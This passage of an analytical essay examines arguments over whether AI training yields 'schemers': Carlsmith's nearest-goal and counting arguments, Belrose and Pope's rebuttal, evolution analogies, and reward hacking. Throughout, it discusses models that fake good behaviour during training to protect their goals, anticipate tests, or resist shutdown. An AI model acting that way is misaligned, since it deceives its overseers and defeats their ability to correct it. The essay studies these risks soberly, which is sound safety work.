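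The argument could be repaired with the premise that a network with so many parameters nearly always has some gradual route. Carlsmith can't rule this out, but doesn't claim to have shown it. He calls the lack of a gradual route a relatively strong objection, but the argument still makes him more worried about schemers.

If gradual routes do exist, the next question is which full-reward goal is nearest. Carlsmith returns to his restaurant analogy, in which there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of Bob's house, so the nearest is probably Chinese. If the restaurants are scattered independently, the chance is 91%. He adds in a footnote that the Chinese restaurants might all be in one neighbourhood. If they were all at a single address, the chance would fall to 9%. Schemer-like goals may be clustered like the Chinese restaurants in that case, because a model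 that cares only about the current episode can't have any of them until it starts caring about something beyond it.

Training before this point also brings the model closer to other goals. A model that has learned to collect round gold objects is already close to one that collects gold coins, which is what its developers rewarded. If its motives are a jumble of habits about the current task, correcting them may require a much smaller change than redirecting them all toward the distant future.

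Hubinger makes a related argument, which he calls the world-model overhang. Once a model knows enough to game its training, he expects a long-term goal to raise its reward a lot and quickly, while corrections to its existing goal would raise it more slowly. Carlsmith objects that making the model want reward for its own sake would work at least as well. The argument then supports expecting some motive for gaming training, but not scheming in particular.

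For training to produce a schemer, a model must become one and remain one until training ends. Carlsmith examines the hypothesis that a schemer's goal would stop changing, or "crystallize". The argument is that a schemer already aims at reward, so changing its goal would not increase reward, and updates will only improve its skills. He tests this by imagining that a trillionaire offers him billions of dollars for charity if he stacks bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain to strengthen whatever led to better stacking. He doubts that he would end up as the same altruist with better technique, and thinks he would probably learn to love well-stacked bricks.

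Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that a schemer's goal could also drift. If wanting paperclips and wanting staples both lead a model to game its training, reward doesn't favor either goal over the other. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, since it would be empowering a successor with some other goal. So the claim that training ends with a schemer also needs a premise about later updates, and Carlsmith leaves that premise open.

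### Counting the optima

The counting argument starts from the premise that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to perform well honestly. Carlsmith concludes that "other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer". The premise is an endpoint claim about how many kinds of model earn high reward, but the conclusion is about which kind training will produce. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we should expect an X. The extra premise is that there is no such reason, and the dispute is about whether that is true.

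Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer this argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They take a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Among the functions that get those 992 right, an astronomical number get nearly all the other problems wrong, and only a tiny share get most of them right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but networks trained on this task do learn to add.

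Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks still got nearly every training example right but scored no better than chance on new ones, and they were often close to the networks that ordinary training finds. This rules out the explanation that ordinary networks do well on new examples because networks can't represent functions that do badly on them.

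Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, we could use it to give any event a 50% chance, because the event either happens or it doesn't.

According to other commenters on the essay, Hubinger answers that we should count parameter settings, not functions. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. One of these commenters illustrates the point with strings of bits, and we can apply it to the addition problem. Memorising 992 answers, each one of 19,999 possible sums, takes about 14,200 bits. Suppose that a rule for addition takes 1,000. Each bit needed to specify a function halves the share of strings that produce it, so strings that add outnumber strings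 that memorise by more than 2^13,000 to one. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, so the parody no longer works.

The corrected count can still favour schemers. Suppose that singling out the intended goal takes 50 bits, while a schemer can have anything in the place where its goal is stored. If the extra machinery for scheming takes 20 bits, schemers outnumber intended models by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. If it takes 60 bits, intended models outnumber schemers by a factor of about a thousand. Hubinger's repair therefore makes the answer depend on relative complexity, and nobody in the exchange had figures for that. The repair also assumes that gradient descent favours functions that many parameter settings produce, and the results of Mingard and colleagues give this assumption some support.

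The commenter who used the bit strings argued that schemers should need very little extra machinery, because a powerful AI must already be able to plan and deceive, whatever its goal. He accepted that scheming also takes extra thinking time, which this count leaves out, but thought the effect might be tiny.

Another commenter asked what counting contributes once we have weighted the possibilities. He gave the example of a coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that it is close to 0.6. He also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals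 would still have fitted the training data.

The strongest response to the coin experiment is that the game-playing agent couldn't scheme. It could only follow whatever goal it had, so putting it in a new situation showed that the goal was wrong. An agent that understands its training can give the right answers in every situation we add, because doing so serves almost any long-term goal. More varied training would then eliminate mistaken goals in agents that can't scheme, but it wouldn't eliminate schemers. This is the main point on which saying that updates add numbers to a model's weights differs from saying that the model wants things. The difference matters only if models reach that level of understanding before training has given them better motives.

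Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Removing a reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it won't happen, so for such a low figure they need evidence about what training favours. As evidence, they write that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must switch behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that long chains of reasoning are hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. Both points are brief, and they left the details for a later post. The second seems weaker for models that write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

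Carlsmith told them that he puts more weight on the weaker version of his argument, which he describes in his report as "centrally a move towards agnosticism". In that version he hardly claims to predict what training will select, so it needs much less revision.

### Evolution as evidence

Turner uses human evolution to argue against inferring a system's motives from what it was selected for. He writes in *Reward is not the optimization target*, "Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, and it did not get IGF optimizers." Inclusive genetic fitness, or IGF, is success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. People want sex, friendship and status, and few of them set out to spread their genes. So selecting for X does not always produce something that pursues X.

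Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same history as a warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, their central thesis is that training methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They support this thesis with the analogy to evolution. Cotra also uses human desires to explain how Alex might end up with strange motives.

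These uses are compatible, because a model could care about neither reward nor what its developers wanted. Turner disagrees with the book about how bad that would be, and the human case doesn't settle the question.

The premise about human evolution describes how far one process had got when somebody looked, so it is neither an endpoint claim nor a marginal one. It isn't evidence of where the process ends, because selection on humans hasn't stopped. Suppose that a heritable desire for many children gives people 1% more descendants per generation, and that 1% of people have it today. The desire would take about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to spread to half the population, and people have known about natural selection for only around seven generations.

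Carlsmith proposes a thought experiment in which technology stays at its present level while selection continues for a vastly longer time. The people who come to dominate might value the spread of their genes for its own sake, might just want as many children as possible, or might belong to groups that have children in order to gain power for their values later. These correspond loosely to models that want reward, models with a goal that closely tracks reward, and schemers. Carlsmith makes no firm prediction and lists reasons to distrust the comparison. Evolution selects genomes that build brains that then learn values, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to value for most of their history, but a language model can read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

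A single person's lifetime may be a closer match for reinforcement learning, as Byrnes suggested in reply to Turner's essay. The reward would then be the brain's own reward signals, which respond to things like food and company. Turner also makes this comparison. He argues that people usually don't try to stimulate their reward circuits directly because they have come to care about things such as dogs, and they can see that direct stimulation would make them stop caring about those things. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because brains seem to do a great deal besides searching for high-reward behaviour, and he doesn't think learning from an internal reward explains the fear of death very well. Turner acknowledges that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it a little, and he regards this as the best remaining evidence that AI systems might too.

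Turner concludes only that the argument from selection is too weak on its own, and evolution provides the counterexample he needs to show this. Yudkowsky and Soares need more than a counterexample, because they have to show which way AI preferences will miss and that the miss will be fatal. On the book's website, they explain why an AI would steer toward something it wasn't trained for: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." That is a counting argument, so it needs the same repair. In their favour, evolution did produce minds that understand what shaped them and use contraception anyway, which is a good reason not to assume that a capable system will adopt the aim it was selected for.

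### From early habits to finished values

Reassuring arguments can involve the same mistake. A reassuring version of Turner's argument begins with a marginal claim, that early rewards strengthen the habits that do the task, such as grabbing trash. It concludes that the finished model will care about the task and not about reward. Turner makes this step when he says that "before the agent can hit the particular attractor of reward-optimization", it will reach a different one and pursue something that accompanied reward in the past. An attractor is a state that a process settles into. Even if the task habits form first, whether the model keeps them depends on every later update. The policy that became a hacker had also looked settled, since it had done honest work more than 99% of the time for over 280,000 updates.

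The state would be permanent if Turner is right that an agent protects its early values. Such an agent would leave its reward button alone because it foresees how pressing the button would change what it wants. He thinks almost any goal would give an agent a reason to protect its values in this way.

Carlsmith's argument about schemers relies on nearly the same premise, that an AI can foresee that training could change what it wants and act to prevent it. Turner's agent does this by avoiding certain rewards, and a schemer does it by earning as much reward as it can. Someone who finds it plausible that Turner's agent could protect its values should take the same possibility seriously for a schemer. Both arguments also face the same problem. An agent can refuse to touch a button, but it can't refuse every ordinary rewarded task, and those tasks keep adjusting its habits for as long as training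 lasts.

Turner also qualifies his argument. He advises developers to keep the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. He says he holds his view of the order in which values form only weakly. He also notes that when training covers a broad range of tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, every task might strengthen thinking about reward, while each task-specific habit is strengthened only by its own task. This is close to the mechanism that *Physics of RL* later put into equations. Turner adds that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

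The growing influence of o3's beliefs about its grader is a reason for caution here, because it shows that habits from early in a run don't always stay dominant.

Good behaviour in testing can encourage a similar step. Suppose researchers train out each bad behaviour they discover, similar ones stop appearing, and eventually they find none. Cotra points out that this would happen whether the model had learned to behave well or to anticipate the tests. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

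### The six arguments side by side

| Argument | Starting premise | Conclusion | Premise that would repair the step | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training game | Endpoint: gaming the raters earns more than honesty | Training makes the model game its raters | Opportunities are common, and gradient descent exploits them | Cotra argues for both, more convincingly for common opportunities |
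| Power-seeking theorems | Endpoint: most reward functions favour keeping options open | Trained agents avoid shutdown | The agent's goal is a random draw from those that fit its training | Krakovna and Kramár, as an assumption |
| Nearest full-reward goal | Mixed: a schemer-like goal is close, and updates take the easiest route | Training produces a schemer | Reward rises at each small step toward scheming, and later updates don't undo the change | Nobody; Carlsmith points out the gap |
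| Counting | Endpoint: more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward | Expect a schemer | Training favours models with many parameter settings, and scheming adds little complexity | Hubinger supplies the way of counting; the complexity is unknown |
| Evolution | Neither: humans don't pursue genetic fitness | Turner: selecting for X needn't produce pursuit of X. Yudkowsky and Soares: AI preferences will be alien and deadly | Turner needs none. Yudkowsky and Soares need an account of which preferences training produces | Yudkowsky and Soares offer a counting argument |
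| Early habits | Marginal: early updates strengthen doing the task | The finished model doesn't seek reward | The model protects its early values through all later updates | Turner, as a prediction |

A reader can put these questions to any argument of this sort:

- Is the conclusion about the best-scoring policy, the next update, or the model that developers will actually release?
- Can you describe a policy that earns just as much reward and lacks the property?
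- How often does training include situations where the property changes the reward, and does the model ever try the behaviour in them?
- Does reward rise all the way from the current model to the predicted one, and will training last long enough to get there?
- What stops later updates from removing the property?
- If the writer counts possibilities, what decides their weights? Would the same count have predicted that neural networks can't generalise?
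- Would you accept the same step if it led to the opposite conclusion?
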